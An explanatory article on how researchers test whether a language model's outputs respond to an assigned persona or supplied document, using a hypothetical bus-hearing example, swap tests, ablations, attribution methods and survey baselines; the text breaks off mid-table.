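# Checking whether a language model's outputs respond to its assigned persona or context

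## What it means for an output to respond to a persona or a document

People often ask language models to take on a persona, such as a retired farmer answering a survey, an impatient customer or a speaker at a simulated town meeting. A prompt may also give the model material to work from, such as a case file, a policy or an earlier conversation. The replies usually sound right, but they might have sounded the same without the persona or the material. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether they would have.

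A *persona* is a description of a person or role the model is to speak or act as. *Context* is any other material supplied for the task. The *brief* is the persona and context for one run.

Survey researchers now use briefs of this kind for *silicon sampling*, in which the model stands in for human respondents. In the usual procedure, described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), the researcher prompts the model with many personas, treats each reply as one draw from that persona's range of possible answers, and combines the replies into an estimate for a population. Software developers use *user simulators*, language models that play the user in a test of another AI system. Role-play products keep one character going over a long conversation, and multi-agent simulations have many characters interact. In every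 case, somebody draws a conclusion from the model's output on the assumption that the model was responding as the assigned person.

Fluent prose in a persona's voice is poor evidence that a model is responding to the persona. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, point out that an agent can write eloquently in the voice of a vegan and then put meat in the shopping cart. They built 2,460 tasks to catch such failures. Each task includes a trait among hundreds of others in a personal profile, sets an everyday errand that never mentions the trait, and mostly scores what the agent did, such as the order it placed, the option it picked or the file it saved. The best of 20 models passed 84.7% of the tasks, so current models follow personas much of the time. But when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both near the top of the ranking, set up a new device for a persona who distrusts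 social media, they used the interface without trouble and installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

### The bus hearing

In a hypothetical example, a model plays a night-shift nurse speaking at a town hearing on bus service. The nurse has no car and finishes work at 5 a.m. The model's context is a notice from the transit office that bus route 12 will lose its 5:10 a.m. run starting next month. The nurse has two minutes to speak.

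Suppose the model writes, "Public transport matters to our community, and I hope the council will think of those who rely on it." This suits the nurse, but it would suit a student or a shopkeeper equally well, and the model would probably have written something similar if the prompt had included only the topic of the hearing, buses. This is a *plausible default*, a reply that fits the brief but that the model would have given without it.

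Now suppose the model writes, "I come off shift at five and I have no car. Without the 5:10 I am stuck at the hospital." This is much harder to produce by accident, because the time of the bus comes from the notice and the speaker's reason for needing that bus comes from the persona.

Even so, one such reply doesn't establish that the model is responding to the persona. "5:10" is the most conspicuous detail in the notice, and a model might copy it into a complaint for any persona, even one who owns two cars. Changing the brief would help test this. If the notice cancels the 2:15 p.m. run instead, the nurse should stop talking about being stranded at dawn. If the nurse owns a car, the complaint should weaken or become one on behalf of colleagues.

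*Responsiveness* is the degree to which outputs change when the relevant part of the brief changes. A single reply can't show it, because it depends on what the model would have done under a different brief. Responsiveness can also vary within one model, which might follow the notice but ignore the persona, or use the persona for questions about buses but not for questions about taxes. Researchers measure responsiveness by *ablation*, which removes part of the brief, or by a *swap test*, which replaces part of it with a different version while holding everything else fixed. Outputs should also show *selectivity*, meaning that a change to the brief alters only what it should.

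### Measuring the change

At ordinary settings a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same brief yields different replies on different runs. A sensible test therefore compares two distributions of answers, one for each brief. For example, the nurse might oppose the new timetable in 70% of speeches when the notice cancels the 5:10 run, but in 40% when it cancels the 2:15 p.m. run.

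The *total variation distance* between two such distributions, P and Q, is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the possible answers *a*:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*a*) − Q(*a*)|

Here that gives ½ (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30. The sum is halved because any share that one answer gains is lost by another, so the sum counts each change twice. A distance of 0 means that the two briefs produce identical distributions, and a distance of 1 means that they have no answer in common. The distance also determines how well someone could guess which brief produced a single answer, if both briefs were equally likely. At a distance of 0.30, the best possible guesser would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

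*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested several other measures on experiments that change one factor in a prompt. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the favoured answer is still "yes", so the flip rate misses the change, whereas the total variation distance would be 0.10. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory, detects this change, but it has no upper limit and becomes infinite when an answer that occurs under one brief never occurs under the other.

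Language models often give the same answer every time they are asked a question. Jang and colleagues took 100 pairs of persona and survey question and put each pair to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, all 50 answers were the same. To compare the model's answers with the distribution it was supposed to produce, they used total variation distance, which still works in such cases because it always lies between 0 and 1.

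One of their experiments illustrates a swap test and shows how its result can be misread. They told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A on all 200 calls. When they reversed the proportions, it always answered B. The instruction clearly affected the answers, but the two requested distributions are 0.40 apart, while the model's two distributions were 1.00 apart. A large distance therefore shows that the output depends on the brief, but not that it changes by the right amount.

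The measure also has limits. It doesn't show direction, so someone has to check whether the nurse became more or less opposed. It treats a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" as equal to a move from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also captures only differences between the categories the researcher chose. If the only category is opposition to the timetable, a speech about being stranded at five in the morning and a speech about community values are classified the same way.

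### How much the answers vary anyway

Two batches of replies from the same brief will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose the nurse opposes the timetable in 70% of runs. Two batches of 50 replies will then show an average distance of about 0.07. With batches of ten, the average rises to about 0.16, and more than one time in five the distance will be 0.30 or more, which is the size of the effect in the worked case. A distance of 0.30 based on ten speeches under each notice is therefore weak evidence that the notice affected the replies.

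The researcher therefore needs a *noise floor*, the distance that chance alone produces between two batches of outputs from the same brief. The researcher draws two batches from the first brief and one from the second, all of the same size. The distance between the briefs has to exceed the distance between the two batches from the same brief. A single pair of batches may be unusually close or far apart by chance, so it is better to repeat the comparison many times. Yang and colleagues did this by pooling the answers from an original prompt and an edited one, randomly reassigning them to two groups 10,000 times, and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one.

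They used 100 descriptions of patients, each with three yes-or-no questions about what care the patient needed. They made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The noise floor, which is how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, depended on the model, so a floor measured on one model can't be used for another. On the question of whether the patient could manage at home, swapping the gender moved both models' answers by nearly the same amount. But the larger model's noise floor was less than half the smaller model's, so its shift stood out from the noise and the smaller model's did not.

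Models also react to changes in wording that preserve meaning, and repeated sampling does not correct for this. In a separate test on 919 medical exam questions, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed it 14.1% of the time. In the experiment with the 100 patients, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced effects above the sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than that of a paraphrase of matching length.

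This result should concern anyone who runs swap tests, but it may overstate the problem. The comparison with paraphrases used different statistics from the comparison with repeated sampling, so some of the drop from 14 to two may come from the change of test. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict. The method does detect real dependence. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The bus hearing test should therefore include a third notice, with the same facts in other words, to check whether cancelling a different bus changes the speeches more than the rewording does.

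The floor can also be high for individual tasks even when the overall pass rate barely varies. Huang and colleagues ran two models three times each on the AgentPersonaBench tasks, changing nothing between runs. For each model and type of task, the overall pass rate had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 percentage points across the three runs. But the verdicts from any two runs matched on only 74% to 92% of individual tasks, so 8% to 26% of them changed even though the persona hadn't. A researcher can trust such a benchmark to rank models whose pass rates are far apart, but needs repeated runs of a single decision to claim that a persona steered it.

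### Plausibility

A reply is plausible if a reader who knows the brief finds it fitting. The weakness of plausibility as evidence is that people judge it one reply at a time.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to politics and hobbies, and had eight models rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale as those personas. On one socially sensitive question, two personas who differed in many respects both got a 3, the neutral rating. Each answer is plausible on its own, since a conservative or a liberal can be neutral about something. The problem appears only when the answers are compared, because the most conservative and most liberal personas clustered at the middle rating on that question. Over all the scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's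 answers. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so the right figure is unknown, but it would be surprising if politics made almost no difference to people's answers on 131 ethical questions.

The opposite problem arises when the persona and the default happen to agree. Suppose that the model favours keeping early buses in 95% of runs without a brief, and in 97% as the nurse. The distance is 0.02, well inside the noise, yet favouring them is still the correct answer for the nurse. The model may have ignored the nurse, or it may have reasoned carefully from the missing car and the early shift and reached the same answer. The measurement cannot distinguish these cases, and collecting more replies to the same question will not help. A low distance is evidence of an ignored brief only when the brief should have changed the answer.

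The remedy is to choose a case in which the brief and the model's default lead to different answers. At the bus hearing, the persona might be a resident who lives beside the depot, is woken by the first engines every morning and wants the early runs cut. If the model still argues for the 5:10 when playing this resident, the persona has not affected its output. The persona has had an effect if the model argues for a later start much more often than it does without the persona.

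For every trait in their benchmark, Huang and colleagues name a contrast value, which is an opposite trait, and design the task so that the two traits lead to different choices. Before they include a task, they ask whether an agent could pass it without using the persona. One task for the vegan persona has three questions, each offering two plant dishes and two meat dishes, so an agent picking at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Random guessing is easier to rule out than a model's own preference for plant dishes. The direct check for such a preference is to run the same task with no persona, or with a persona who loves steak.

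### Consistency

A model is consistent if it gives much the same answers whenever it is given the same persona or document. Consistency doesn't show that the persona affects the answers, because a model that ignores its persona can also be perfectly consistent. It is easy to mistake for such evidence because people with settled views are consistent too.

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, come close to showing exactly that. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types into 24 personas, and ran 50 separate agents for each. All 1,200 agents looked at the same 50 photographs of urban scenes and rated each from negative to positive in five steps. Agents with the same persona agreed with one another to a remarkable degree: for the median combination of persona and photograph, 98% gave the same rating.

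Agents with different personas mostly agreed as well. On a scale from −2 to +2, low-income personas rated the scenes 0.28 points lower on average than high-income ones. Conservative and progressive personas differed by 0.10 points, and male and female personas did not differ at all. The differences among the 24 personas were highly statistically significant, but with nearly 60,000 ratings, even a small effect can be. The effect size (an epsilon-squared of 0.0078) means that the persona accounted for under 1% of the variation in ratings. That figure slightly understates the effect of the personas, because the pooled ratings also include variation between scenes, such as a pleasant park and a wrecked street, which is much larger. The gaps in average rating are a better guide, and they are also small.

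Much of the agreement within a persona comes from the sampling settings. Da Silva and colleagues ran the model with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much a model's word choice varies, and at 0.1 it hardly varies at all. The agents would presumably have repeated themselves with any persona or with none.

The researchers also ran the model with no persona, as an "impartial image annotator". Five such runs matched human annotators' ratings better than the full set of personas did. On the five-step scale, the neutral version scored 0.433 and the personas 0.309 on macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives each step equal weight. Adding a persona pushed ratings to the extremes, whichever persona was used. With personas, 78% of the model's ratings were fully negative or fully positive, compared with about 65% without personas and 35% among the human annotators.

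The study covers only one small model, 50 photographs and personas that consist of four bare labels. The human ratings were not split by income or politics, so they don't show how far the personas *should* have differed. Men and women, for example, may really see a rubble-strewn street alike. The result also does not hold everywhere. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where the personas differed in how strongly they showed signs of ADHD, the persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores. Da Silva and colleagues do show that a model can repeat itself almost perfectly within a persona while differing very little between personas, so repetition alone is not evidence of responsiveness.

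A model's answers can also stay consistent over time without getting any closer to people's. The blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran one survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human respondents and with synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human results.

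### Realism

Realism means the output resembles what actual people in that position say and do. Measuring it requires actual people, which is expensive, so researchers often skip it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people. It uses tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. The people played the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. An index from 0 to 100 measures likeness to the human customers by averaging six scores: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how the customer handles clarification, reactions to errors, how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, and how closely the customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.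 Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

The simulators used their briefs, but they didn't write like human customers. In one task the customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o asked for the right return, gave the right name and postcode in a complete, cheerful sentence, and finished in three turns. The human in the same role typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had trouble logging in, couldn't identify the order and took eight turns. Across all tasks, 29% of human turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators were easier customers, so the agent being tested succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with them, compared with 63.6% with people.

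Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this on 50 of the tasks with GPT-5-mini by telling the simulator to behave more like a real customer. They used a persona prompt to instruct the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite phrase | 11% | 44% | 28% |
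| Share of all words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model responded to the prompt, so the prompt would have looked successful in a swap test. The model's politeness fell by more than a third and it held back a little more information at the start, which brought it closer to how people behave. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do, showed less emotion despite the instruction to show frustration, and became less realistic overall.

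Zhou and colleagues call this a small first experiment and do not conclude that prompting can never close the gap. Their word counts are crude, and their human customers were paid volunteers playing a part, who may have cared less about the air purifier than its owner would. The newest simulators they tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also older than the best models now available. Newer models may well do better, but they would need to be compared with people, because general ability did not reliably predict realism among the 31 simulators tested.

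A model can also respond too strongly to a persona. Xiao and colleagues gave their personas a personality questionnaire as well as the ethical scenarios. They assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of traits such as extraversion. In the models that followed these levels most faithfully, the high and low personas differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compared this with the differences psychologists usually find between groups of people, about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. The personas were sorted by the trait itself, so this comparison is too harsh. But if a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by roughly four standard deviations, and the gaps in these models were still two or three times as large.

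Survey research has found the same exaggeration. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to inflate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. In a companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) adds that surveys of "digital twins", models briefed to stand in for particular people, estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A simulated Republican who differs sharply from a simulated Democrat would score well on a swap test, even if real Republicans think something else. A model that matched a group's opinions could still misrepresent its individual members, and Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins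 do not yet represent individuals accurately.

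## Removing or replacing the document the model was given

A researcher can test whether the transit notice affects the nurse's speeches by removing the notice from the prompt, running the model again and comparing the two sets of speeches. This ablation is easy to run, but it changes several things at once, so a difference between the sets has more than one possible cause. Replacing the notice with other documents helps to separate these causes.

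### Four versions of the bus hearing

In the run with no document, the prompt keeps the persona, the topic of the hearing and the instruction to speak for two minutes. According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), an empty context is the standard setting for finding out which facts a model already has. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), the researchers recorded each model's unaided answer before showing it any evidence. Suppose that 65% of speeches at the bus hearing oppose cuts to early buses without the notice, and 70% oppose them with it. The notice has then added little, however well the speeches fit it.

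Removing the notice also shortens the prompt and takes away its official tone, and either change could affect the speeches. To control for this, the researcher replaces it with an irrelevant notice about lost property, from the same office and with the same length and layout. If these speeches resemble the ones with no document, the mere presence of a notice doesn't change them.

Filler text should not contain a possible answer to the question, because that can affect the model's output. If the question is about bus times, for example, a lost-property notice used as filler should not mention any. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes an experiment on questions that models had answered wrongly from memory. The researchers supplied a document with the right answer, then added the model's old wrong answer after the words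 "Unrelated text". On every dataset, this made the models more likely to keep the wrong answer.

In the run with the wrong document, the model gets the same kind of notice from another case, such as one announcing the end of Sunday evening service on route 40. The nurse should talk about Sunday evenings or tell the council that the change doesn't affect her. If she still complains about losing a dawn bus, the complaint comes from the persona or from the model's general expectations about nurses and buses.

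The most precise test uses paired copies that differ in one fact. Suppose the researcher changes the bus time in the notice from "5:10" to "4:10". Length, tone and layout stay the same, so a difference above the noise floor must come from that one digit. The nurse finishes work at five and could never have caught a 4:10 bus, so she should stop saying that the schedule change will strand her. A model that merely copies times from the notice would have her say that she is stuck at the hospital without the 4:10.

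The researcher has to carry the edit through the whole document. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of altered passages. In one set, the whole passage supports a false claim, so a passage that moves Paris to Asia also describes the city's Asian traditions. The other set is real web text with one name replaced at its first mention. One of these passages introduces "autonomic" motor neurons and then describes somatic ones, so a model that answers "somatic" may be using more of the passage than a model that answers "autonomic".

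### Invented names and dates

A right answer is poor evidence that a model used a document if the model could have answered without it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), small models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters answered between 11% and 40% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test, without seeing the passages that contain the answers. Versions trained on anonymised text answered fewer than 2%.

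Researchers can invent details that the model can't have learned in training, such as the timetable of a fictional route 12. The details should also be hard to guess, because a model that reads that the nurse finishes at five might guess a bus at ten past. A better notice would cancel the 5:07 from Tellwick Rise and offer a shuttle that passengers must book by 19 March. Suppose the model names 5:07 in 2% of speeches written without the notice. If the notice had no effect, the chance of five or more speeches out of ten naming that time would be less than one in a million. Ten speeches can therefore be enough to show that the notice affected the output, though not whether it shaped the nurse's argument.

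Invented details test whether a model uses the document at all, because nothing in its training competes with a detail like the 5:07 from Tellwick Rise. A document that contradicts what the model learned in training instead tests which of the two the model follows. When Ho and colleagues supplied a passage crediting macOS to the BBC, a Llama model replied that this was a mistake and named Apple. The model had obviously processed the passage, but it rejected the claim. A model that does badly on contradictory documents can still do perfectly well on invented details.

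### Finding the sentences that mattered

These tests treat the document as a whole or change one chosen fact. To find out which sentences an answer depended on, researchers can delete many different combinations of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Give the model the full document and the question, and keep its answer, *R*.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, keeping each with probability one half. Record the result as a list *v*, with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence deleted.
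3. Compute *f*(*v*), the probability that the model would produce the original answer *R* from the shortened document.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*) = log [*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))], which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit the linear model *g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ by LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero.
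7. Rank the sentences by their weights *w*ⱼ.

The penalty in step 6 reduces the number of deletions the method needs, because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in documents, and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

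ContextCite's weights identify the sentences that caused an answer, which may not be the ones that support it. If the model misreads a sentence about the 5:10 bus and writes that the whole route is closing, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence would find nothing.

Repeated information is harder to handle. Suppose the notice mentions the cancelled run in its opening paragraph and again in a timetable. The nurse's original sentence has a probability of 0.90 if either mention remains and 0.10 if both are gone. Deleting one sentence at a time would give both mentions a score of zero, as if the notice had no effect. Random deletion removes both in a quarter of runs, so it detects them. Before the LASSO penalty, each mention gets a weight of 2.2, half of the 4.4-point gap in log-odds. The linear model ranks the mentions correctly, but it predicts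 that removing one lowers the probability to 0.75, when it actually stays at 0.90.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns once to predict the effects of deletions from the model's attention, the weights that govern how much each word draws on earlier ones, so new answers need no further deletions. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to long conversations with AI agents, where a reply may depend on a message that itself depended on an earlier one. Tracing these dependencies back turn by turn improved ContextCite's results for every model tested. Attention-based scoring still did better, finding the original source in 82% to 89% of cases on a customer-service benchmark, compared with 76% to 80% for ContextCite, and it needed one pass through the model instead of 64. Cohen-Wang and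 colleagues had found attention nearly as good as their own method on one model and quite poor on another, so anyone using it should check it against real deletions on the same model.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each piece of a prompt, with a proven bound on the error. For an error of about ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the output responds smoothly as the model gradually masks out parts of the text. The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. The method estimates the effect of removing one piece at a time, so the repeated bus time would still score zero.

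It may be possible to estimate a model's reliance on a document without deleting the document. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) do this using a part of the model's internal state that has almost no direct effect on its choice of words. When they scrambled this part in Qwen3-8B, the share of cases in which the model favoured the passage's answer over a conflicting one fell from 88% to 22% on one dataset. Its recall of facts about cities, tested without a passage, fell only from 100% to 99%. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which most commercial developers don't give.

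### When a document contradicts the model's training

Experiments with documents that contradict a model's own answers have produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, which used fluent and consistent false passages, models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages, but he inferred this from the earlier studies and didn't test it.

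He tested how the setup of the conflict affects the answer. He took 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and wrote a confident false sentence for each. In one condition, the model saw the false sentence followed by the question. In another, it had answered the question in an earlier turn and then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

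| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When he told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. This instruction had a larger effect than anything else he varied. The earlier turn also had an effect, but for GPT-5.5 only if the model had actually produced the answer there. When he instead wrote "You said" and quoted the answer in the same prompt, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. For the two open-weight models, quoting the answer was enough to lower the rate, from 84.7% to 70.0% for Llama and from 96.0% to 80.2% for DeepSeek.

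Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek showed similar drops, while Gemini's rate hardly changed.

These rates are easy to overinterpret. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced an answer that was already wrong. Relying on a confident sentence about an obscure film is reasonable when the model can't otherwise name the director. The scoring also used text matching, which can miscount answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. Ho and colleagues warn that models often do this, so they had a model judge read each answer in full.

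The results also provide little evidence about how models use ordinary documents. A single sentence placed directly before the question is about as prominent as a document can be. A model that adopts that sentence 99% of the time might still miss a notice on page six of a council report that the 5:07 bus is cancelled, where nothing in its training contradicts the notice and nothing draws attention to it. To find out, a researcher would have to test the model with the notice placed that deep in a long report.

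### When an irrelevant document suppresses a known answer

A document can also change an answer without contributing anything to it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first identified facts that each of six models could recall without a document. They then asked questions that required those facts while showing the model a document that was irrelevant, contradictory or only part of what it needed. The irrelevant documents were still close to the topic. For a question about the shape of the earth, one might contain only the fact that the earth orbits the sun. All three kinds of document led the models to disregard knowledge they had, and on scientific questions every model did so in more than 60% of cases. Jeripity Venkata quotes this figure for factual and commonsense questions as well,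 but Cheng and colleagues give it only for scientific ones.

Their most striking result concerns science questions that combined a new fact from the document with one the model already knew. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 36% of these questions without the document, and for 60% when the document supplied the new fact. Telling it that the document was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge reduced this to 27%. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, chose "unknown" less often with the document than without it. The size of the effect today is uncertain, because all the models date from 2024 and offering "unknown" as a multiple-choice answer may encourage models to pick it.

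*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tracks this in newer systems with the Parametric Suppression Rate. This is the share of questions a model answers correctly without a document that it gets wrong once it starts retrieving documents. The rate was high in some models and low in others.

Removing a document can show that it suppresses a topic, but not why. Suppose the nurse describes the walk home at dawn in most speeches with no document, but in hardly any with the transit notice. The contents of the notice may have given her something better to talk about, or any official notice may have the same effect. If mentions of the walk also disappear when the lost-property notice replaces the transit notice, the contents of the transit notice can't be the whole explanation.

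### Removing the persona from a simulated meeting

Researchers can remove parts of a persona in the same way. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) did this in *Point of Order*, in a setting close to the bus hearing. They turned recordings of a court, a school board and a district council into transcripts labelled by speaker, and had three open-weight models simulate meetings as the real participants. Each prompt included a description of the person, sample utterances, statistics about their speech, the meeting's topics and participants, and an instruction naming the person to play. The researchers also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the real transcripts.

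They measured persona fidelity in three ways. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts things the person really said. The other two measures score the simulated remarks, using classifiers trained on real speech. The fool rate is the share of simulated remarks that a classifier labels as the target speaker's. Attribution accuracy is the share that another classifier assigns to the right person out of six to eight speakers, so random guessing would score about 0.14.

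Merrill and Srivastava write that removing the persona material sharply reduced both classifier scores in models without fine-tuning. Their own figures don't show this:

| Prompt | Fool rate, not fine-tuned | Attribution, not fine-tuned | Fool rate, fine-tuned | Attribution, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| No description, samples or statistics | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
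| No meeting topics | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| No system prompt at all | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Without the persona material, both scores rose slightly, by less than their margins of error. Removing the list of topics hurt the scores more than removing everything about the person except the name. The scores fell sharply only when the researchers removed the whole prompt, including the instruction to speak as a participant. The models then often wrote summaries instead of speeches. This drop is evidence that the models needed to be told their task, not that they had been using the persona.

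The personas may still have had effects that these scores miss. The classifiers measure how closely a remark resembles the speaker's real ones, and vocabulary tied to a topic or role probably helps a remark pass. A profile could change which side a board member takes without making the remark sound more like that member. Checking this would require comparing positions as well as style.

The fine-tuned models scored about as well with no system prompt as the other models did with the full prompt. Fine-tuning had evidently stored something about the speakers in the models themselves, which no change to the prompt can remove.

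### Quoting a document and acting on it

When the nurse names the 5:07 from Tellwick Rise, the notice has clearly affected what she says. It may not have affected her position, since the model might have her oppose any bus cut and take only the time from the notice. Asking the model why it took that position doesn't settle this, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

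A better test is to ask for something that depends on the document but doesn't appear in it. Ho and colleagues regard repetition of a planted answer as weak evidence that a model has taken up the fact, so they also ask questions whose answers follow from it. For example, if the planted fact is that the BBC developed macOS, it follows that the company behind macOS is based in Britain. They keep a question only if the true and planted facts lead to different answers, the answer isn't in the passage, and the model can supply the second fact (where the BBC is based) without help. The model must also not give the answer implied by the planted fact when it sees the unaltered test passage.

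At the bus hearing, the researcher could have the nurse vote on a proposal to restore the cancelled run by cutting an afternoon one. The notice doesn't recommend voting either way, so to vote in her own interest, the nurse has to combine the time of the cancelled bus with the end of her shift. Changing 5:10 to 4:10 should remove her reason to vote yes.

Removing the persona and the notice one at a time can mislead because this decision needs both, so the researcher should run all four combinations. Suppose the model votes yes in 50% of runs with neither, 55% with the persona alone, 55% with the notice alone and 90% with both. Removing either one from the full brief lowers the rate by 35 points. Those two drops add up to 70 points, but removing both lowers the rate by only 40. Each source adds 5 points by itself, and the other 30 appear only when the model has both.

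## Matching answers to the persona that produced them

Removing or replacing a persona shows whether the outputs change, but not whether the persona brings them closer to what that person would say. When a model has answered in the role of many different people, a researcher can test this by checking whether each set of answers fits its own persona better than it fits the other personas. The clearest case is a survey that real people have already taken. The researcher writes a persona for each respondent, has the model answer as that person, and compares the model's answers with the respondent's.

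### High accuracy without the persona

Suppose two residents at the bus hearing, A and B, rate three proposals from 0 to 100: keeping the early buses, adding a bus lane and raising fares. A answers 90, 40 and 20. B answers 70, 60 and 20. A model ignores both personas and answers 80, 50 and 20 for each. Each of these numbers is an *item mean*, the average human answer to that question.

The model gave both residents identical answers, yet those answers correlate about 0.97 with A's and 0.94 with B's, and they miss by less than 7 points on average. The high correlations come from the questions, since both residents like early buses and dislike higher fares, and any sensible guess puts the three proposals in roughly the right order. Even B's real answers correlate 0.84 with A's, so a model that mixed up the two residents completely would still seem to do well.

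The *item-mean baseline* predicts each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same question, without using any information about the person. If a model is no more accurate than this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that it used the persona.

Researchers have rarely made the comparison. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human participants in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. Of the 52 that used the models in experiments and supported their use, 35 tested at most whether the model's averages matched people's. Another 11 compared the distributions of answers, and only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported the item-mean baseline.

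### Subtracting the averages and shuffling the personas

To test whether a model distinguishes between people, the researcher subtracts each question's item mean from both the human answers and the model's answers, leaving each answer's deviation from the average. A's deviations are +10, −10 and 0, and B's are −10, +10 and 0. The researcher then correlates the model's deviations with the human ones. The table shows the result for four possible models.

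| Answers as A | Answers as B | Average error | Correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50, 20 | 80, 50, 20 | 6.7 | undefined |
| 82, 48, 20 | 78, 52, 20 | 5.3 | 1 |
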